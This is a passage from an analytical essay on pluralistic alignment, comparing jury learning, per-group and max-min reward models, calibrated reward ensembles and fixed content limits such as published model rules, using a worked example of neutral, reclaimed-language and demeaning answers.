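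If group membership predicts votes poorly, reserving a jury seat for "a woman" or "a conservative" gives the developer little control over the verdict. Choosing individual jurors by their past ratings gives much more control, but it comes close to choosing the verdict first and then picking jurors who will reach it.

Dissenting jurors are also the hardest to simulate. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets. Within a dataset, a rater who disagreed with others one standard deviation more than average had a squared prediction error higher by 2.5% of the squared rating range, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. The study is correlational and didn't test jury learning, but it suggests that a developer who seats a minority to hear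 its dissent may get an unreliable imitation of that dissent, and that collecting more ratings from the same people may not fix this.

There are two partial remedies. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) use a language model in place of raters and spend a limited budget for human ratings on the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst. This improved estimates for those groups on politeness and offensiveness tasks. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can often estimate a group's overall opinion better than human raters can, including raters from that group, partly because the models' estimates vary less. That would help a developer who wants a jury seat to represent the group's average view, but it would leave out members who disagree with that view.

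A developer can also avoid allotting seats by training a set of reward models whose disagreements match those among raters, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). This method doesn't sort anyone into groups, so it avoids collecting sensitive personal data, which Gordon and colleagues acknowledge could leak. But a group's influence again depends on how many of its members are in the data, which jury learning was designed to change.

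### Seats for a preference that conflicts with a safety norm

The moderators in the study mostly wanted to protect people. Ten of the 16 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted, and six expected their juries to rate more comments as toxic. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) offers some support for their view, citing a study in which Black raters were more likely than white raters to call anti-Black posts offensive. But the same study found that conservative raters tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist. Replacing some of those raters with speakers of the dialect could make a jury more lenient towards such posts. Gordon and colleagues report the share of verdicts that flipped but not the direction, so their study doesn't show whether the moderators' juries were stricter overall.

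When a harm is disputed, the developer may want a jury that is stricter about attacks on a group and more lenient about the group's own speech. But jury seats can also go to people who favour abuse. In the worked example, the minority wants both the harmless reclaimed language (B) and the answer that demeans a third group (C). Suppose twelve jurors from the two groups score the answers by their own utilities.

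| Minority seats out of 12 | Average for A (neutral) | Average for B (reclaimed language) | Average for C (demeans a third group) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.17 | A |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.83 | C |

B wins when the minority has five to eight seats. A developer who chooses six would allow the harmless speech and block the harmful answer, but only because, with these invented utilities, the harmless speech happens to need fewer minority seats than the harmful answer. If the jurors instead rank the answers and the Borda count decides, A wins when the minority has fewer than six seats, C wins when it has more, and B never wins outright. The same people hold both preferences, so giving them more seats strengthens both.

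Changing the jury with the topic works better in this case. The developer could seat minority raters for questions about the minority's own language and third-group raters for jokes about the third group. This would require recruiting raters from the third group, because the worked example has none and the interface that Gordon and colleagues built doesn't allow a jury to include a group with too few raters. Someone must also decide whom each answer affects. A platform whose users enjoy the jokes could choose a different rule and fill the whole jury with its regular users.

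A developer could also select jurors by attitude. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists a dataset that records raters' racial attitudes and beliefs about free speech. Developers could use such records to keep hostile raters off a jury or to fill a jury with them.

### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Gordon and colleagues concede that if a developer seats racist jurors, deliberately or not, the model will be racist. They argue that jury learning offers procedural justice, meaning that they vouch for how the decision is made and not for its outcome. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives in a public version of the interface. People with a stake in the decision could then object, in something like a Batson challenge, named after the 1986 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not exclude jurors because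 of their race.

This reply is partly convincing. A pooled model can also learn from racist raters, and nobody outside the company would know how much weight they had. If the jury is published, critics can at least object to its makeup. But publication helps only if the critics have some power over the platform. When a community whose members enjoy demeaning outsiders picks a jury from among themselves, everyone with a say may be content with the result.

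The Batson analogy also addresses only wrongful exclusion, whereas the objection to a racist jury concerns whom the developer included. Courts handle inclusion through the challenge for cause, in which a judge removes a juror who can't be impartial. A developer who wanted an equivalent would need a standard for deciding which raters are unfit. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of documentation questions for people who build datasets, asks whether any perspectives would be harmful to include and how the builders screened them out. Fleisig and colleagues likewise urge developers to state the bounds of acceptable disagreement, which usually stay implicit. Both recommendations are sensible, but to follow them a developer must decide what counts as harmful before any juror votes.

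A distinction from the philosopher John Rawls helps explain why. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes a fair lottery as pure procedural justice, because no particular winner is the right one and a fair draw makes the outcome just. In a criminal trial, the defendant either did it or didn't, so even a properly run trial can convict an innocent person. Choosing a chatbot's tone is fairly close to the lottery, but judging answer C is closer to the trial, since C harms the third group whatever the jury decides. If that is right, a jury that approves C has made a mistake, even if it was selected openly.

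Coyne classes jury learning with the methods that treat raters as an authority. Raters have that authority only if they are a representative sample of the public and their verdict is a reasonable view of what "harmful" means. A jury that a developer picks by hand doesn't automatically meet either condition, so it isn't necessarily a fair way to settle disagreements about harm. The moderators' juries weren't representative, and weren't meant to be.

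A better reason to give the targets of abuse extra seats is what they know about the harm. But if jurors are chosen for their knowledge, their verdict is evidence, and the developer should check it against other evidence. Raters who merely enjoy C have no comparable claim to a seat, because their enjoyment is not evidence of what C does to the people it demeans. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, holds that we have reason to accept real juries' verdicts both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are selected by chance. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another, while jury learning only predicts how each person would vote alone.

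Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use juries to avoid blame for its moderation decisions, and they insist that the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does. Coyne describes a similar danger, "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits the public with decisions that the company largely controlled. In jury learning, the company chooses the raters, allots the seats and sets the rule that turns votes into a verdict.

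## A separate reward model for each group

A jury still reaches one verdict, so a group with two seats out of twelve usually loses. A developer can avoid this vote by training a separate reward model for each group and deciding later how to use the predictions.

One advantage is that the developer can see what each group wants. A pooled reward model can match the population as a whole and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one of which chooses a certain answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall rate of 50% right. Pooling also favours compromise answers, which can be bland, as Halpern and colleagues note, while a group reward model records strong tastes. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*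 (2026) attributes the harm to minorities to the averaging itself, and argues that corrections made after deployment treat only the symptoms.

The other advantage is that nobody has to be outvoted. If the minority prefers answer B, which uses reclaimed language, to the neutral answer A, the developer can offer minority users a chatbot that uses reclaimed language, while majority users keep the neutral one.

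### Finding the groups

The developer can sort raters by declared traits such as country, age or religion. Anyone can check such groups, but people who share a trait often disagree, and a narrower group gives its reward model fewer raters to learn from. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using declared traits to define and audit a population without assuming that its members share one viewpoint.

Clustering instead groups raters by the choices they make, so the developer doesn't need to ask about their backgrounds. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) used it in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* on conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated their helpers' messages. The algorithm assigns each user to whichever of two language models better predicts that user's conversations, retrains both models, and repeats.

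However, a cluster may be hard to interpret. To study the two groups, Fu and colleagues first counted users as the majority if they gave four or five stars to more than 60% of messages. These users accounted for 81.4% of conversations. The majority gave high ratings to 94% of emotionally supportive messages and 91% of messages with questions or advice, compared with 44% and 33% for the minority. Both groups rated emotional support highly more often than questions or advice, and the minority was mostly harder to please. Researchers need to test separately whether a set of raters shares a consistent preference.

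Latent-variable methods describe each person by a few numbers inferred from their ratings, rather than assigning them to a distinct group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. PAL treats each user as a weighted mixture of a few learned prototypes, so it can adapt to a new user from a handful of ratings. VPL compresses a user's preferences into a hidden variable that the reward model's scores depend on.

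With the group reward models trained, the developer can train either one language model that balances their scores or a separate language model for each group. Separate models avoid the compromises between groups that a single model must make, but the developer has to know which model to give each user, or let users choose. *APPA* (2026) adds that reward models for many groups require a prohibitive amount of computing, and that training them requires gathering sensitive preference data in one place.

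### Serving the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed a widely studied way to balance groups. They start by proving that pooled training must shortchange some of them. Take the reward a group would get from a language model trained for it alone, and subtract what it gets from a model trained on pooled ratings. The difference is at least

$$c \, \varepsilon \, (1 - \eta)$$

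where η is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on technical features of the models. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual tastes.

Their remedy follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells a society to raise the welfare of whoever has least. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) \Big)$$

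Here π is the language model, r_u(x, y) is the score that group u's reward model gives to answer y for prompt x, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the model's answers. The KL term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that rater's choices.
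3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process settles.
4. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's current answers the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the majority was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The clustering steps sorted all the simulated raters correctly by the fourth round.

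The researchers then measured how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the untrained model's. For one pair of groups, max-min training scored 57.5% and 60.0%, while pooled training with a ten-to-one imbalance scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the raters used for max-min training appear to have been evenly split, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training on balanced data, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Max-min training still scored 8 points higher than this for the second group, though the test used only 50 prompts.

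In a smaller experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups. When the groups want incompatible things, max-min training has to leave one of them with less of what it wants.

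A developer can also choose a milder rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that max-min is the extreme case of a family of rules. For the worked example, with 80% of raters in the majority, the family is

$$M_p = \left(0.8\,u_{\text{maj}}^{\,p} + 0.2\,u_{\text{min}}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where u_maj and u_min are an answer's utilities to the two groups. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and A beats B by 0.84 to 0.64. At p = −1 low utilities count for more, and B beats A by 0.63 to 0.56. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest utility matters. The choice of p thus decides the dispute between A and B, and no rating tells the developer what p should be.

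In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh suggest building a small portfolio of language models that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of such rules. Someone still has to choose a rule, but people can compare the results first, which makes the choice more visible.

### When the worst-off group is small

Max-min training depends on an accurate reward model for the worst-off group, which may also be the group with the fewest ratings. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and they came close to the majority's only when that share reached about 20%.

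If a group supplies N_u comparisons, the bound on the error in its reward model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_u. A 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, so its bound is about ten times as large as it would be if its reward model could learn from all 10,000.

The proposed fix lets the groups share part of their reward models. Each group's score for an answer becomes a weighted sum of K traits:

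$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, t_k(x,y)$$

The model learns the traits t_k from all raters' data and separate weights w_{u,k} for each group, so it has much less to learn from the minority's few ratings alone.

In a new film-review test, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority put 70% of the weight on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, while max-min training with the true rewards reached 0.81. A second test used school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correctness. With a 5% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29, while training with the true rewards reached 0.41. Larger minorities scored higher with separate reward models than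 with sharing: 0.32 versus 0.28 for a 15% minority, and 0.30 versus 0.27 for a 20% minority.

Sharing therefore seems worthwhile for very small groups and possibly harmful for larger ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the two groups a common trait in each test, which their method relies on. Real groups probably share many traits too, such as a preference for accurate answers, but neither test involved content that anyone considered harmful.

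Max-min training also has to identify the worst-off group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove how much extra data is enough for this. The amount grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the gap between the groups, so halving that measure multiplies the amount by 16.

### Reward models without group labels

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does not sort raters into groups, partly because people's preferences shift with context. It uses a set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the reward models that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.8.

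Training adds one reward model at a time, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave. On four datasets, only two to four reward models together matched how raters split better than any single reward model that always takes one side could. The method needs several raters for each comparison, and many developers pay for only one.

A calibrated set doesn't necessarily contain anyone's actual point of view. In the worked example, one perfectly calibrated set has a reward model with weight 0.8 that ranks the answers A, B, C, and another with weight 0.2 that ranks them C, B, A. These are the true groups. But the following set fits the same comparisons perfectly:

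| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | A, C, B |
| 0.2 | B, C, A |

Suppose the developer trains a language model on each reward model and, for each request, picks one of the language models at random in proportion to the weights. If each gives the answer its reward model scores highest, the models for the true groups produce A 80% of the time and C, which demeans a third group, 20% of the time. The models for the alternative set produce A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and never C. The developer can't tell which set is right from comparisons that don't include raters' identities.

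The method also lets the developer remove outlying reward models. Each reward model has a disagreement score, Φ, which is the probability that it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater about a randomly chosen pair of answers. The developer picks a number b of at least 2. With perfect calibration, a reward model is an outlier if its Φ is more than b times the lowest score that any reward model could achieve. Imperfect calibration adds a margin to this threshold. A theorem guarantees that outliers have a combined weight of at most 1/(b − 1), and that removing them does limited damage to calibration.

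This protects only against reward models that are extreme in the sense of being unpopular. If the developer recovers the true groups in the worked example, the majority's reward model has a Φ of 0.2, the lowest possible, and the minority's has a Φ of 0.8. For any b below 4, the minority's reward model is an outlier, and removing it discards the harmless preference for B over A along with the preference for C. A prejudice that most raters share would easily pass the test. For highly contested or sensitive subjects, the paper recommends a neutral answer or a refusal over calibration.

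### Learning less from the sharpest disagreements

Oh and colleagues build a reward model for each country, starting from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), makes two changes to ordinary training. First, it drops pairs on which the country's raters and the global model agree, because they teach the new model little about that country. Specifically, it keeps a pair only if the global model gives the raters' preferred answer a probability below a threshold, such as 0.5, of being the better one. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

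$$W = \min\left(e^{(g_+ - g_-)/T},\; 1\right)$$

where g₊ and g₋ are the global model's scores for the answers that the raters preferred and rejected, and T controls how quickly the weight falls. With T at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer higher by 1, and 0.05 if it does so by 3.

The researchers tested the method on raters from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. For each country, they measured accuracy on all test pairs and on the pairs where its raters disagreed with the global model.

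| Training method | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the country disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's data, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Dropping pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Both | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The tuned method is slightly better than ordinary training on the usual measure. With a larger reward model, the best version gained almost nothing (63.0% against 62.9%).

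The last column raises the question of whether the weighting quietly overrides the raters' preferences. Used alone, it makes a country's reward model worse at predicting that country's raters on the pairs where they differ from the mainstream. Oh and colleagues partly intend this. They treat very high accuracy on those pairs as a possible sign of bias, and they say cultural alignment shouldn't become a way to entrench harmful content. They also say they don't assume the global model is correct, and that W measures disagreement, not whether content is good or bad.

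Some of the disagreement is clearly error. One of the most divergent answers in the data was advice on slicing a cheesecake that trailed off into computer code, and a reward model loses nothing by ignoring it. But W also fell to 0.25 for a Canadian rater's harmless preference for an answer that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong.

The worked example makes the difficulty clearer. Take the pooled scores as the global model's: about 0.97 for A, 0 for B and −0.97 for C. With T at 1, the minority's preference for harmless B over A has a weight of 0.38. Its preference for C over B, which favours demeaning outsiders, has the same weight, because the two gaps in score are equal. (Its preference for C over A has a weight of 0.14.)

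So the weighting partly overrides the group, even though no one has judged the content harmful. It is milder than a ban, and a developer can publish the formula and adjust T. But people who read only that a reward model "represents Chile" wouldn't learn that its training gave less weight to Chileans the more they disagreed with the global model. A developer who wants to suppress harmful preferences would do better to say which ones and why.

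### What max-min does in the worked example

Suppose the developer has accurate reward models for both groups in the worked example and must choose one answer. The table shows the original utilities and a second version in which the majority dislikes C less and the minority likes B less.

| Answer | Original: majority, minority | Lowest | Changed: majority, minority | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
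| A: neutral | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B: reclaimed language | 0.6, 0.8 | **0.6** | 0.6, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: demeans a third group | 0, 1.0 | 0 | 0.3, 1.0 | **0.3** |

With the original utilities, max-min picks B, which pooling nearly eliminated. This is the method at its best, since the minority keeps its harmless speech and the majority gives up 0.4. If the developer instead trains a language model for each group, the majority's picks A and the minority's picks C. Every rater then has their favourite answer, and the cost falls on the third group. (In the fasting example, a language model for the extreme fasters would likewise encourage longer fasts, but there the cost would fall on its own users.)

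With the changed utilities, max-min picks C. Both groups of raters still rank the answers as before, and C still does the same harm to the third group. Only the strength of the raters' preferences has changed. Letting the language model vary its answers doesn't help much, because the mixture that is best for the worse-off group gives C about 53% of the time and A the rest.

The result also depends on how the two groups' scores compare, which the ratings don't determine. Adding 1 to all of the minority's original scores makes max-min pick A, and subtracting 1 makes it pick C, although neither change affects the gaps between the scores or, therefore, the minority's predicted choices. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the form of the reward models so that the comparison is well defined, but whether this puts the two groups on a fair scale can't be checked against the raters' choices. Rescaling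 each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would make B win in both versions of the example, but that would spare the third group only because C happens to be the majority's least favourite answer. If both groups of raters liked C best, every rule for balancing them would choose it.

Max-min protects only the groups that have a reward model. Suppose the developer recruits raters from the third group, who value A and B at 1 and C at 0. With the changed utilities, the lowest values become 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, so max-min selects B again. To protect everyone this way, a developer would have to recruit raters from every group that some answer might hurt, including people who never use the chatbot. Groups without raters therefore have to be protected by a separate limit on harm.

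## Fixed limits that no group's preference can override

Answer C, which demeans a third group, can rank first if its supporters have enough votes under pooling, enough seats under jury learning, or strong enough feelings under max-min training. A developer who sets a fixed limit removes some answers before counting anyone's preferences, however sincere or widespread.

Such a limit can leave a minority slightly or much worse off. In the worked example, suppose a minority user has a language model trained on the minority's own reward model. Without a limit, the user gets C, worth 1.0 to them. An accurate limit removes C to protect the third group, and the user gets B, the reclaimed language, worth 0.8. A limit that also removes B leaves only A, worth 0.2, and this further loss of 0.6 protects nobody. The case for fixed limits therefore depends on what they contain and who writes them.

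### Competence within constraints

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target for AI. They propose a "floor" made up of one objective and three constraints. In symbols, with y standing for an answer, it is

$$\max_{y}\;\text{competence}(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\ \text{being accurate, honest and lawful}$$

A competent answer is accurate enough to solve the user's actual problem. An honest answer contains nothing that is false or misleading by the model's own probabilities. Lawfulness mainly means not helping people fabricate evidence, pay bribes or evade the courts.

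An answer that breaks a constraint is unacceptable however strongly a group prefers it, whereas a strong enough preference can outweigh even a heavy penalty. Refusing satisfies all three constraints, so the model can always refuse, but Kazeev and Phan reserve refusals for requests that have no useful answer within the constraints. Their model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if doing so would keep a patient taking it.

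They admit that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. So in practice they settle for a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's, and developers would tighten it as institutions allow. That is sensible, but it means local custom still influences how strict the constraints are.

On this view, models should allow a good deal of pluralism within the fixed limits. A model should adapt its language, formality and assumptions to the user, for example by working out which country's law applies to a question about a contract. It should also adapt its advice where people reasonably differ, as they do over individualism and collectivism or growth and conservation. Career advice that ignores a user's duties to family is, on this view, incompetent. But the model should not treat bribery as acceptable because it is common locally, or reproduce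 misogyny in proportion to how common it is in a population.

### How a coherent preference can do damage

Kazeev and Phan argue that raters' preferences can be coherent and sensible for each person but still bad for their society. Where employers and officials favour their own relatives, each person has reason to do the same and to distrust strangers. These habits keep the system going, because anyone who follows impersonal rules loses out. A model trained on local approval would give people fluent help with connections and informal payments, which would make the system harder to leave.

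The argument applies to majorities as well as minorities. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called taking a bribe "never justifiable", and an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. A model must either accommodate such views where they dominate or override them by design. Kazeev and Phan conclude that no neutral option exists on these subjects and that developers should state their limits openly.

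Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can say a practice is common or easy even if they hate it. In four Arab countries, about nine in ten people said that getting a job through connections is common, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Research on the African slave trades is better evidence that values themselves do harm. It found lower trust today among descendants of the peoples most affected, which shows how long a damaging outlook can last, but not how much a chatbot would add to it.

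The floor can also harm individuals. An applicant who gets advice only on the official procedure may stay unemployed while rivals ask relatives for help. Getting a job through a relative is often legal, so it isn't clear that the lawfulness constraint forbids helping with it.

### Is the floor legitimate, and whose culture is it?

One objection is that a company has no democratic authority to impose such limits. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can produce a bad norm, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that preference training isn't democratic either, because it follows whichever raters the annotation budget happened to cover, while explicit rules are at least open to criticism.

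The first reply, that a popular norm can be wrong, is true, but a correct norm can also come from someone with no right to impose it. The second reply is a good criticism of ordinary pooled training, but it doesn't apply to a proposal to have a representative public body write the limits. Kazeev and Phan are wary of negotiated standards because people who hold harmful values would take part in the negotiation. They do want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it, but they say this needs no new institution and leave the floor to the existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes. Nobody in that arrangement has to answer a challenge, and it is unclear how much a challenge could change a floor they call non-negotiable.

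Another objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are Western values presented as universal ones. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has an external benchmark that doesn't depend on what a population likes. One can check accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's internal probabilities, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably to everyone. People with almost any goals also need accurate information and predictable rules.

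This argument defends accuracy well, but it gives much weaker support to the limits that bear on minority preferences. A demeaning joke such as C asserts nothing, deceives nobody and in many places breaks no law, so it could pass all three constraints. Kazeev and Phan mention that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, but the argument from external benchmarks gives no way to decide where to put them. They also say that gender roles have no external benchmark. By their test, a value without one counts as a legitimate tradeoff if encoding it breaks no constraint, yet they place misogyny below the floor.

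Physical punishment raises the same difficulty. It remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the objection to it must rest on its effects on children. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome measures competence, and a parent's goal may be immediate obedience. To rule out advice to use physical punishment, they also need the premise that the child's welfare limits what the parent may ask for. That premise concerns harm to others and must be defended separately.

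### Who may set which limit

Another proposal concerns the people who set limits more than the content of the limits. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, start from the prospect of language models that adapt to each user. They think a user might reasonably want a rude or sarcastic model, but that a racist or extremist one would harm other people. They divide the rules into three tiers:

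1. *Immutable restrictions* cover answers that national or supranational law very probably forbids, such as terrorist content, written sexual material about children and threats of violence. The model provider, which makes the language model available, must enforce them.
2. *Optional restrictions and requirements* reflect the values of the model provider or of an application provider, which builds a product on the model. A company might require the model to present several views on cannabis laws, for example.
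3. *Tailored requirements* are what the user wants, within the bounds of the first two tiers.

No lower-tier rule can override a higher-tier one. If the model provider forbids advice on making bombs, neither an application provider nor a user can allow it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model should mostly refuse requests that break a first-tier rule, but might answer those that break a second-tier rule with a warning or an offer of support.

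Kirk and colleagues put illegal content in the first tier but acknowledge that they haven't said which other rules belong in which tier. They compare the problem to Britain's Online Safety Bill, whose early drafts treated illegal content separately from content that was "legal but harmful". Most conflicts between minority preferences and safety norms fall into the second category, for which the paper offers providers no principle. Kirk and colleagues called the framework a first version and planned to interview users, companies and policymakers before revising it.

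The framework also gives a lot of power to whoever acts first. A provider's restriction binds every application built on its model, even those with tolerant communities. But anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt a freely available model and ignore all three tiers.

Tying the first tier to law gives it a claim to legitimacy, at least in a democracy, but the law's faults carry over too. According to a UN report that Kazeev and Phan cite, 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. One of those governments could require a model to suppress information that a gay user wants, and the lower tiers could not restore it. Kazeev and Phan say a developer should read such a law as narrowly as possible, leave out only what it must, and disclose the omission where that is legal. If the law compels the model to state a falsehood, no answer satisfies their constraints,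 and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

### What developers' published rules fix

The major developers now publish rules that work somewhat like these tiers. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system rules. The three lower levels are rules that companies building on the model can change, rules that users can change by asking, and guidelines that context alone can override.

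| Content | Level | What can change the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Nothing, though factual educational discussion is allowed |
| Detailed instructions for weapons or illicit activities | Root | Nothing, though general facts are allowed |
| Slurs and demeaning language aimed at protected groups | Root | Nothing, though critical or educational references are allowed |
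| Erotica and extreme gore | System | OpenAI only, though artistic, scientific and news contexts are allowed |
| Insults unrelated to protected traits | User | An explicit request |
| Swearing | Guideline | Context, such as a request to talk like a pirate |

Small differences in a request can determine whether the model should fulfil it. The model should calculate the volume of a one-metre spherical bomb for a user who merely asks, but should decline if the user says they are building one. It may describe methamphetamine in general terms but not give quantities or temperatures. A beginner who asks how to use a chainsaw should get safety-minded help. The model may write an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people.

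In OpenAI's fasting example, a user asks how to starve without others noticing, and the approved reply declines and offers to look for alternatives. The example illustrates a mental health default that users can change, but a separate root rule forbids encouraging self-harm. Whether a community of extreme fasters can get encouragement therefore depends on whether a very long fast counts as self-harm, and its members would say it does not.

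OpenAI promises that in its own products, including ChatGPT, personalisation will never override anything above guideline level. A group reward model used there could adjust the tone of its group's answers, but it couldn't relax the rule on slurs. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Later revisions have mostly added protections for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say these cover areas including sexualised roleplay, dangerous activities and substance misuse. The notes on the August 2026 revision mention further guidance for teenagers and small edits, but no change to the rules for adults on slurs, erotica or hazardous information.

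Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 contains "hard constraints", such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses rigid rules only for these constraints and otherwise wants the model to apply broad principles with judgement. Anthropic also describes supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and ways of weighing its own instructions against those of operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. This approach leaves more room for unusual but harmless requests, though a group whose request is refused has no precise rule to dispute.

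### Telling safety from the majority's taste

The main objection to fixed limits is that a majority can include its own tastes in them as if they were safety rules. OpenAI's rule on slurs shows how this could happen. Its exception covers references from an objective point of view, in critical, analytical or educational contexts. Friendly use among members of a group doesn't qualify, so a strict reading would block answer B. A more lenient reading would allow it, because the rule concerns hateful content that targets a protected group. Under either reading, the group's members can't lift the rule themselves.

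The history of the rules suggests that they partly reflect taste. The first Model Spec, which OpenAI published in May 2024, had a rule against "not safe for work" content in general but discouraged hate only by default. By October 2025, the rule on hateful content was at the highest level and the rule on erotica was one level below it. OpenAI was also exploring ways to offer erotica to adults after many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", although erotica had not become safer. OpenAI also says that one aim of the Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, which is different from protecting users or outsiders.

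The process for writing the rules doesn't exclude taste either. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company also collects public feedback. It reports that real consensus is often possible once people write the tradeoffs down precisely, but agreement within one company is weak evidence of what a minority outside it would accept. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with being unusually transparent, including about generally putting its own interests before those of users, but thinks it could have been more transparent.

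Kazeev and Phan's benchmark can be used to test whether a limit prevents injury or only reflects raters' approval. If a developer says that a reclaimed word injures people, researchers can look for the injury among the people the word once targeted. If the only evidence is that other raters dislike the word, the limit reflects approval. A ban on bioweapons instructions passes easily, since the deaths it aims to prevent don't depend on anyone's attitude. The test is less decisive for C, because someone must first decide whether humiliation counts as an injury, and how much humiliation is enough.

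OpenAI says it imposes root rules only where it believes they are necessary for the whole range of developers and users. One way to apply this is to ask whether a default, which users can change, would give the same protection. If the majority merely finds the reclaimed word unpleasant, a default against it protects them and lets minority users opt out. A default against C would fail because the people switching it off would not be the people it protects. By this standard, the limit on C should be fixed and the limit on B should not.

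OpenAI also considers what a refusal would prevent. It lets the model translate or summarise restricted text that a user supplies, because the user already has the text and could easily process it with other tools. The same reasoning weakens the case for banning a word that the group uses every day or a single demeaning joke, though it applies less to jokes if a model could produce thousands of new ones for a user to post.

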